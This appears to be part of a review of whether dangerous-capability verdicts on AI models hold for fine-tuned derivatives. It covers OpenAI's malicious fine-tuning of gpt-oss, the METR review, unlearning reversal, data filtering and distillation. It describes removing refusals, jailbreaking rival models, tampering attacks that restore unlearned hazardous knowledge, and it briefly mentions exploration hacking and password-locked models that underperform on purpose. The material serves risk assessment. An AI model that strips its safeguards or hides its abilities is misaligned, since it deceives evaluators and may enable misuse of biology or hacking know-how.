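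Models that use tools seem to gain the most from fine-tuning. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that, after three rounds of reinforcement learning, did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the dispute, since Yue and colleagues' base models often needed far more to catch up. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do on questions where each search depended on the result of the last, but not on pure reasoning. The experiment was small, with one 7-billion-parameter model and 200 training problems.

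Long tasks might be different because gains at each step compound. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the base model gets each one right 60% of the time, and one error ruins the whole attempt. The model would succeed about once in 27,000 attempts, and would have only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Training that raises its success rate on each step to 95% would raise its success rate on the whole task to 36%. Anyone measuring only whole tasks would conclude that the model had acquired a new ability, even though it had learned no new step. Real agents can sometimes recover from errors, so the contrast would be less extreme, but the dispute over whether fine-tuning unlocks abilities or teaches them may partly depend on whether people measure steps or whole tasks.

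### What carries over to dangerous capabilities

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. A computer can also check whether a model has extracted the secret from a program in a hacking challenge, so an attacker can use automatic rewards and let the model try hundreds of times. Serious attacks also take many steps and use many tools, and reinforcement learning seems to add most under these conditions. The results should therefore carry over to hacking reasonably well.

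These results carry over less clearly to biology. Laboratory protocols are hard to check quickly, and a failed attempt could waste weeks, so automatic rewards are harder to come by. Biology also depends more on knowing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and found that longer thinking doesn't yet help much on such tasks. However, the *s1* training raised scores on GPQA's science questions by 7.6 points before the model was forced to think longer. The training examples covered 50 subject areas in a classification that centres on mathematics, so a fairly harmless set of exercises had made the model better at graduate science.

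Fine-tuning can overturn a below-threshold verdict based on single attempts, even if it only unlocks capabilities the model already had. If a novice can't tell a good protocol from a bad one, a model that gives the right protocol once in 100 attempts is of little use to them. Training that raises this to 60 in 100 makes the model much more dangerous, although Yue and colleagues would say that it had learned nothing new.

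Assessors can get an early warning at little expense by giving a model many attempts at each task. If Yue and colleagues are right, a base model's score when allowed several hundred attempts per task roughly indicates how reliable reinforcement learning could make it. OpenAI gave GPT-4o only ten attempts at each hacking challenge, and a challenge that a model solves in 1% of attempts has only about a 10% chance of being solved in ten. Likewise, if all 100 of GPT-4o's failed autonomy trials had been attempts at the same task, they would still have been compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. A success rate that low poses little danger by itself, but reinforcement learning can raise it.

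The kind of training is therefore a better guide to a derivative's capabilities than how dangerous the data looks. Training GPT-4o to solve mathematics problems through long reasoning would give it practice at careful reasoning, which training on bad car advice did not, even though mathematics looks as harmless as car maintenance. Under OpenAI's footnote 6 on derivatives, the mathematics training should count as a reason to believe that capability has increased.

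### Verdicts older than the training method

An assessor can't test the effect of a training method that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI published its assessment of GPT-4o in August 2024 and released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, the following month. The published tests therefore give little evidence of what GPT-4o could do after the kind of reasoning training that soon became standard, although OpenAI's staff may have known more than they published.

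The *s1* result shows how quickly fine-tuning can make a capability assessment out of date. Suppose AIME had been a test of dangerous capability with a threshold of 50%, and an assessor had examined Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in the autumn of 2024. The model scored 26.7%, so even a generous safety margin of 20 points would have left it below the threshold. The assessor would have made no mistake by the standards of the day, but a few months later anyone with the published recipe and seven processor-hours could have produced a derivative that scored 56.7%.

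Whether the verdict holds for a derivative made later depends partly on when the derivative's training method became available and whether the assessor tried anything comparable. Fine-tuning on a few thousand ordinary examples was routine long before 2024, and a competent assessor would have allowed for it. Reasoning training was not yet routine then, and methods for training agents are still changing quickly. *Exploration Hacking* argues that a developer has a stronger safety case if dangerous abilities fail to appear even after reinforcement learning aimed at bringing them out. A later method could still bring out abilities that this training missed.

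## OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

OpenAI tried this kind of training on gpt-oss-120b before publishing the model's weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment and calls the method malicious fine-tuning. A developer trains its own model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field to find out what an attacker could do with the weights.

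OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the ordinary model was below OpenAI's High threshold in all three categories the company tracks. Wallace and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could raise it to that threshold in biology or cybersecurity. They left out AI research because they thought the model was too far below the threshold for a modest amount of extra training to reach it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either field.

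### The imagined attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker who understands machine learning, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

That budget is close to what the original training run may have cost. The run took 2.1 million processor-hours, which comes to about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. So the attacker's main handicaps are probably a lack of expertise and the cost of the experiments needed before a successful run. Wallace and colleagues don't report what their own fine-tuning cost, and it is unclear whether they used as much computing as the attacker could.

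OpenAI's testers almost certainly had more skill than attackers would, though, as Clymer's human-bounding elicitation requires. They used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which few attackers could have matched in 2025.

OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. The model still did about as well as before on GPQA's science questions. OpenAI then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. The biology version practised using a web browser while it reasoned, and trained on biology questions and on laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors. The cybersecurity version worked on 264 hacking challenges in a computer terminal. It could also browse the web, so OpenAI blocked sites that had published solutions. OpenAI described the method only in general terms and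 did not release the fine-tuned weights.

For comparison, Wallace and colleagues tested three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also tested OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High in both fields. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

### How much of the biology gain came from training

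Four internal tests covered biology. One has multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually pick up in a laboratory or from colleagues. Gryphon Free Response requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model has to explain what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench uses the same task, but with procedures that experts wrote down from their own work and that can't be found online.

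The table gives percentages from the paper's charts, as transcribed in Papernotes' summary. Each column from "Refusals removed" to "With biology training" adds something to the one before. The last column shows OpenAI's expert baselines, which it calculated differently for different tests.

| Test | Released model | Refusals removed | With browsing | With biology training | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
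| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 80 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. Removing refusals raised its score by 62.5 points, which was 87% of the 71.5 points it eventually gained. An assessor who had tested only the released model would have put it 20 points below the experts, although its knowledge was enough to score 40 points above them.

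On the other three tests, the model rarely refused to begin with, so removing refusals made little difference. The four-point drop on ProtocolQA could easily be noise, since the test has only 108 questions.

Browsing accounts for nearly all of the gain on tacit knowledge. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can connect it to a browser without changing the weights, so this gain comes mostly from better tools. The specialised biology training added 0.3 points on tacit knowledge, 4.6 on Gryphon Free Response, 2.6 on ProtocolQA and 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench. These figures don't fully separate the two effects, because the specialised training also gave the model practice at browsing. Still, if OpenAI had stopped at a refusal-free variant with a browser, it would have come within five points of its final result on each test.

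SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. These scores also come from the paper's charts.

| SecureBio test | Refusals removed | With browsing | With biology training | DeepSeek R1 with browsing | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 42.2 | 38.2 | 36.4 | 44.8 | – |
| Working with human pathogens | 48.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 49.0 |
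| Molecular biology methods | 47.9 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 44.3 | 47.5 |
| Rare expert knowledge | 42.0 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 43.1 | 54.8 |

After the specialised training, scores fell slightly on three of these tests and rose by 0.3 points on the fourth. The small improvements on OpenAI's own tests may therefore come more from practice on similar questions than from any general improvement in biology.

Wallace and colleagues say the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with browsing. For the latter, they used Perplexity Deep Research, which is apparently built on the DeepSeek model. The chart values support the comparison with DeepSeek on three of the four tests. On the fourth, virology, the fine-tuned model scored more than eight points lower than DeepSeek, so its average across all four is only one point higher.

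The virology results also show why a worst-case estimate shouldn't depend on a single version of the model. The variant with neither a browser nor biology training scored highest, at 42.2, while OpenAI's most heavily trained version scored 36.4. An attacker interested in virology could use the higher-scoring variant, so 42.2 is the figure to compare with a threshold.

OpenAI also tried using more computing on each question by having the model answer it many times independently and taking the most common answer. This didn't improve results on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting. However, voting is a poor way to find rare abilities, because if a model gets the right answer only once in fifty attempts, the most common answer will nearly always be wrong.

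### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity training achieved less. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional-level hacking challenges that the testers had kept out of the training data, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below o3.

Wallace and colleagues also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where completing an attack required chaining several steps. They expected that a security professional could solve all five. Every model scored 0% without hints. The paper implies that hints led to some successes, while the model card reports that no model solved a scenario even with hints. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each test, and a model with a true success rate of nearly 10% could still fail all 30.

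Removing refusals could not improve the results, because the original model never refused in these tests. Meta, however, suspected that soft refusals lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on Cybench. When Wallace and colleagues examined the failures, they found that the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. A model that gives up and offers general advice could appear to be politely refusing. Lack of ability is the more likely explanation in OpenAI's runs, but Meta used different software and prompts, so soft refusals may still have lowered the score in its runs.

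The browser also helped little. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up helpful information only 4% of the time.

The testers then had gpt-oss imitate successful solutions written by a precursor of o3. In a separate experiment, they let it propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither method raised its score by more than four points.

They also estimated how often the model would have to retry. Their formula extends the pass@*k* measure:

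pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the success rate of a single attempt, and α describes how much each new attempt adds. α is 1 if attempts are independent and lower if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If *p* were 10% and attempts were independent, the model would solve 75% of the challenges after 14 tries. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to reach 75% on the professional challenges, which with the same *p* would mean an α of about 0.44.

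They point out that 367 attempts may be practical for someone privately searching open-source code for weaknesses, but would probably deter an attacker who needs to stay unnoticed on a live system. That assessment is fair for the model they tested, but less reassuring for a later derivative. Yue and colleagues' work suggests that reinforcement learning is good at making rare successes frequent, and a model that can eventually solve three quarters of the professional challenges would have plenty of rare successes to reinforce.

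OpenAI's own reinforcement learning may have achieved so little because the 367 figure, extrapolated from a fitted curve, overstates what the model can eventually solve. Another possibility is that 264 challenges were too few. Wallace and colleagues prefer the explanation that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools, so there was little capability left to bring out. This fits METR's earlier finding that a competently fine-tuned GPT-4 was hard to improve much further.

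A control experiment like Greenblatt and colleagues' password locks would help decide between these explanations. If OpenAI's cybersecurity training had recovered a known hidden ability in another model, its failure to find one in gpt-oss would be stronger evidence that gpt-oss had none. The biology experiment had a similar check for refusals, since the jump from 0 to 62.5 showed that the training to remove them worked. Wallace and colleagues report no such check for the training meant to raise ability.

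### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on the method before the release. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11.

METR published its own account in October 2025. METR had made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, but the numbers in METR's table add up to eight. METR considered five of the six urgent ones implemented and the other partly addressed.

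Some of the changes were substantial. METR had asked for more attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests OpenAI was then using. The ProtocolQA result could therefore determine whether OpenAI classed a model as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. It also added the protocols with deliberate errors to the training data, and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability.

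OpenAI rejected a suggestion to estimate what someone could do with gpt-oss and a closed model together. An attacker could send the harmless-looking parts of a project to a stronger closed model and use gpt-oss only for the parts that the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that the estimate would reveal little, because most of the test questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones and its closed models already answered nearly all of them. That is true of the tests, but it leaves a realistic kind of misuse unmeasured. This gap matters for derivatives in general, because a fairly weak model that doesn't refuse may be most useful to an attacker as a supplement to a strong model that does.

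The recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI says it makes a holistic judgement and has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't tell METR what those thresholds are or how it arrived at them. Outsiders can therefore examine the scores but can't check how OpenAI used them to reach its verdict.

OpenAI accepted only those recommendations from METR's review that it could carry out within 14 business days. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR also needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft.

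METR was not asked to consider a case that is especially important for derivatives, in which an organisation with more resources than the imagined attacker makes gpt-oss more capable, whether on purpose or by accident. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the weights. The start-up has already paid a very large *b*, the cost of making a derivative, and an attacker can build on the retrained model. OpenAI's test provides little evidence about such a model, because the combined spending could be far more than the test allowed for. The attacker could run the model without much difficulty, since gpt-oss-120b fits on a single high-end processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

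### From "below o3" to "below High"

There is no public threshold for High, so the paper's argument relies on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored no better than o3, so gpt-oss should be below High too.

The comparison only requires that a model with o3's actual scores is below High, so it matters little that o3 had no malicious fine-tuning of its own, though such training might have made it more dangerous. If OpenAI was wrong that o3 was below High, it was probably wrong about gpt-oss too, and that mistake would be harder to correct because the gpt-oss weights are public.

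The gap between gpt-oss and o3 varies widely between tests. On Gryphon Free Response, gpt-oss was half a point behind. On tacit knowledge, it was 1.2 points behind according to the paper's chart but one point ahead according to the text, and either way the two are practically level. The conclusion that gpt-oss fell short of o3 in biology therefore depends mostly on ProtocolQA, where the gap is 11 points, and TroubleshootingBench, where it is 6.5.

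These gaps are four to six times as large as the gains from the specialised biology training on the same tests. A derivative would need considerably better training than OpenAI's to match o3, and even then it would be below High by OpenAI's assessment. However, a score near 28% on a 108-question test has a margin of error of about eight points in either direction, so the size of the ProtocolQA gap is imprecise. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, and OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology before it released gpt-oss.

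Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated the model. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. They used simple supporting software, and other researchers have had better results with systems that divide work among several agents. They also did no additional pre-training, which might have taught the model biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data (see "Knowledge that was removed, never learned or brought in from outside").

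None of this is very worrying for ordinary derivatives. Fine-tuning gpt-oss on customer-service conversations or bad advice about cars does much less to raise its dangerous capabilities than OpenAI's deliberate attempt did. Because OpenAI fine-tuned the model on the dangerous tasks, its below-threshold verdict is better evidence about such derivatives than almost any other open model's verdict is about its own. The verdict is doubtful for derivatives made with large new datasets, elaborate agent software or better training methods.

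### The rivals had less help

OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already get from other open models. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models maliciously, and they ran DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen without a browser in the internal biology tests. They relied on jailbreak prompts and repeated attempts to get past refusals.

This unequal treatment strengthens OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss. A rival that matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss without the same help would probably do better with it. A fairer comparison is with the refusal-free gpt-oss without a browser, which at least one rival beat on three of the four internal tests. The exception is TroubleshootingBench, where even the released gpt-oss scored 23.0 and the best rival scored 18.4, so the release did add some capability.

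The experiment can establish little about the worst case for the rival models, because they did not receive the additional training given to gpt-oss. Kimi K2 scored 74.6 on tacit knowledge without a browser. If browsing had helped it as much as it helped gpt-oss, it would have scored about 83, above the expert baseline of 80, though this is only a guess. Comparing gpt-oss with these rivals can support a claim that its release adds little danger, but it leaves open whether the whole group is already too dangerous.

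Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of comparisons with existing models. Each release in a series could add only a little to what was already available, but together they could carry open models past the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes only that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited.

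### Whether anyone has repeated the test

No developer appears to have published a comparable test of another open model by early December 2026. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model its researchers knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Meta, for example, had not yet done such tests for CWM.

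Agreement is growing that developers should run worst-case tests. In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a developer of open models, jointly published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. It also recommends that developers act at lower capability levels when the weights will be public, because most deployment safeguards are then unavailable.

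The outside evaluation of Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 matched the first stage of OpenAI's experiment, the removal of refusals. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, also from 2026, describes a pilot benchmark in which open models with their refusals removed had almost no guardrails left. Neither test shows how much determined training in biology or hacking could add to a model's capabilities.

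For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers had access to an unreleased variant of a closed OpenAI model that lacked the model's biological safeguards. Testing such a variant is useful for measuring ability without refusals, but it isn't malicious fine-tuning.

A developer repeating the test today would have trouble using OpenAI's argument. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 exceeded all expert human scores on SecureBio's fixed biology tests. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. If a new open model already outperforms o3 before any malicious training, its developer can't show that the model is below High by comparing it with o3. The developer would need an explicit threshold, which METR had asked OpenAI to publish.

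OpenAI's verdict on gpt-oss has also become less reliable, even though the weights are the same, because post-training methods have improved. Anthropic informally estimates that each year of these improvements is equivalent to tripling training compute. At that rate, the 16 months since the release would be equivalent to a little more than a fourfold increase. Nobody has published how many points that would add to gpt-oss's score on ProtocolQA. OpenAI could find out by rerunning its experiment on the original weights with current methods, which would give a much better idea of whether the 2025 verdict still holds for the derivatives people are making now.

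## Knowledge that was removed, never learned or brought in from outside

OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning could only teach gpt-oss what was in the practice tasks and data. Someone with better data might add more, depending partly on why the model scored low. Some developers train dangerous knowledge out of a finished model, and others keep it out of the training data from the start. Both approaches can produce the same low score, but what it takes to raise that score differs greatly between them.

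### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that tries to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. The simplest method runs ordinary training in reverse. The trainer makes the unwanted texts less probable while training normally on other texts, so that the rest of the model's knowledge survives:

total loss = −(loss on texts to forget) + α · (loss on texts to keep)

A larger α protects general ability better but makes the model forget less. RMU, a popular alternative, disrupts the model's internal signals on text about the forbidden topic and tries to preserve them on other text.

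A model may then score no better than chance on a biology test, either because the knowledge is gone from its weights or because it is still there but no longer appears in the model's answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a way to tell these apart. They chose facts that could not be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining gave no clue to the tested facts, so a model that got them right must have kept them through the unlearning.

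They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tried three unlearning methods. Besides the historical dates, they used general-knowledge questions and a version of the WMDP hazardous-knowledge test without overlapping questions. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pre-training, retraining on only 628 questions gave a recovery rate of at least 88% with every removal method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. As a check, a model was trained on the made-up birthdays of some invented people and was then asked about others it had never seen. It got at most 31% right, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so this kind of retraining doesn't accidentally teach the tested facts.

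Unlearning worked better on facts that the researchers had just taught the model by fine-tuning. For invented birthdays, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Guessing would give about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the answers, so most of that knowledge may really be gone. But a base model's dangerous knowledge comes mostly from pre-training, so demonstrating unlearning on newly taught facts will make the method look better than it is.

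The test works for separate facts but not for a skill such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent pieces. The high recovery rates are also more informative than low ones would have been, because a low rate could mean either that the knowledge had gone or that the model hid each fact in a different way.

### How little training reverses it

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. They then tried to restore the biology knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with the model's weights or internal signals. The table gives WMDP biology scores in per cent for four of the methods, where chance is 25. The last column gives the quality of the model's ordinary conversation on a scale from 0 to 1.

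| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting struck the best balance between forgetting and general ability. However, the best prompt attack raised the treated model's score by 2 points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40, so an assessor who tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that almost none of the knowledge could be recovered.

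Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. Tamper attack resistance held up much better, but it had badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

Fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge even when the training data is unrelated to it. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore the original performance. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model unlearned with RMU. Somebody who fine-tunes an unlearned model on customer-service conversations could therefore unknowingly restore its knowledge of pathogens.

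A low score after unlearning is therefore very weak evidence about how derivatives will score. The model's score before unlearning is a better estimate. In the table, that score is 70%, and the best tampering attacks restored the unlearned model to about that level. If the original model was above the capability threshold, the developer should assume that many derivatives of the unlearned model will be too.

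### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead screen the pre-training documents and drop those about a dangerous topic, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design and differed in how strictly the researchers had filtered the data.

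The stricter filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms, such as "filoviruses" and laboratory terms like "reverse genetics", and dropped any document containing at least two of them. That removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version had a small language model check the flagged documents in the final stage and keep the harmless ones. Even the most elaborate filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

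The unfiltered model scored 43% on WMDP biology questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone, and the strictly filtered model scored 35%. When the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, the scores were 36% and 24%, and chance is 25%. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. But the unfiltered model had little biology knowledge to begin with, since Llama 3.1 8B scores 65% on the first set of questions. The filter removed a modest amount of knowledge from a weak model, and a stronger model would have had more for it to remove.

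O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. They report substantial resistance to this training throughout, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had shown. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid the protection in models that had received only unlearning-style training.

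This last result suggests that a below-threshold verdict should still hold for most derivatives if it relies on the base model never having learned something, because harmless fine-tuning can't bring out knowledge that isn't there.

An attacker who already has the right documents may need little computing to restore the missing knowledge. The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the model's pre-training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat the 10,000 steps as roughly enough to recover the lost performance, and estimate that the computing would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing is no great obstacle and expect the data to be the bottleneck. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and they are fairly harmless stand-ins. Truly dangerous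 material would probably take more money and rarer expertise to assemble.

### When the missing data are public

Maiwald and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict the properties of proteins, and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the larger models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which are mostly available for free in public databases, restored nearly all the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model. The tests measured prediction and did not directly measure the ability to cause harm.

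Another of their experiments matters more for ordinary derivatives. They fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its score on viral mutations still rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before that model received the same fine-tuning. The unfiltered model also improved with the training and stayed ahead, but a threshold stays the same however other models score, so an assessor should count the filtered model's rise as a real gain. Filtering out a topic evidently doesn't stop a model from getting better at it through training on related topics.

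Some evidence suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and compared removing individual medical words and phrases with removing whole documents. After words and phrases were removed, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with one thirtieth of the computing.

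The same difference appeared when they tried to reverse the filtering. After they removed individual tokens, restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as reversing RMU, but after they removed whole documents, it took only 1.5 times as much. *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered by document, reported a much larger, tenfold advantage. The two teams filtered out different subjects and measured recovery differently, so it's hard to say how much protection a developer should expect.

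### Supplying the facts in the prompt

Filtering training data keeps facts out of a model, but the model can still use those facts when a prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each question with the abstract that contained the answer. Unlearning-style training made the models worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract attached.

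A search tool can supply the missing facts in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with such a tool could look the facts up directly, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact but less convincing for an agent that reads hundreds of papers and works out which matter, so an assessor who relies on filtering should test the model with a browser.

### Why halving the biology data did little for gpt-oss

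OpenAI also filtered the pre-training data for gpt-oss. According to Wallace and colleagues, it removed hazardous material with the filters it had built for GPT-4o and roughly halved several biology datasets. They trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general abilities, to stop refusing. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology because its biology data had not been reduced in the same way. It didn't, and gpt-oss scored about as well as its general ability would suggest.

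This result need not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments tested different things. Halving the number of documents leaves most facts in place. If a fact appears in ten documents and a developer drops half of all documents at random, the chance that all ten disappear is 1 in 1,024. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on the topic, even though this meant losing many harmless ones.

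O'Brien and colleagues' comparison is also better controlled, because their models were identical apart from the filtering. gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products, and other differences in their training could have hidden a small loss of knowledge. OpenAI's biology tests also involve more reasoning, such as finding the error in a laboratory procedure, and a strong general model can use reasoning to make up for some missing facts.

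*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how the developer does it. It adds that developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes precise comparisons difficult. So an outsider who reads that a company "filtered" its data can't tell whether the model is more like those in *Deep Ignorance* or more like gpt-oss.

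Wallace and colleagues cautiously suggest that attackers may not get quick gains from further pre-training gpt-oss on biology. This is plausible for ordinary biology texts, since doubling the number of them made no visible difference to o4-mini. But that result is much weaker evidence about the hazardous material that OpenAI's filters were meant to catch, because nobody tested adding that material back.

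### Distillation

Fine-tuning can also bring in knowledge and methods from a stronger model. In distillation, a trainer fine-tunes a weaker model to imitate the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher, and those answers can contain things the weaker model never learned.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek measured how much difference this makes by comparing two derivatives of the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. It trained the other only to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had written. The scores are percentages of correct answers on the first attempt.

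| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. Taking the other model's most common answer from 64 attempts raised its AIME score only to 60.0%.

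Suppose again that AIME measured a dangerous capability, this time with a threshold of 70%. An assessor who put the Qwen model through that reinforcement learning would have measured 47%. Adding a generous margin of 20 points would have raised the result to 67%, still below the threshold. Yet a derivative trained on R1's outputs would have exceeded it. The assessor would have missed this by testing only what the model could learn from its own attempts.

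DeepSeek acknowledges that longer or better reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap. Some of the distilled model's gain may also have come from abilities it had before distillation, since Muennighoff and colleagues got a similar Qwen model to 56.7% on AIME with only 1,000 training examples.

Distillation also works in dangerous subjects. In 2026, researchers reported that training open models on a stronger model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap between them and an unrestricted frontier model in hazardous chemistry.

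Teacher models also improve after the assessment, so someone who fine-tunes a model in December 2026 can use much stronger teachers than were available to a developer who tested the same weights in early 2025.

### Which data carry information the base model lacks

No test of a base model can limit what outside data might add, unless the assessor had the same data or something equally informative.

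In the extreme case, a trainer could fine-tune a weak model to memorise a dangerous document word for word. The model would then recite it regardless of how the base model had scored, so the base model's result doesn't cover this case. The trainer gains nothing because they already had the document, but everyone who downloads the fine-tuned model gets a copy.

The most informative fine-tuning data are answers from a stronger model, worked solutions by specialists, documents on a subject that the developer filtered out, and knowledge that experts haven't published, such as laboratory know-how or a private list of software flaws. Wallace and colleagues point out that assembling some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so getting this kind of data is often the hard part of making a dangerous derivative.

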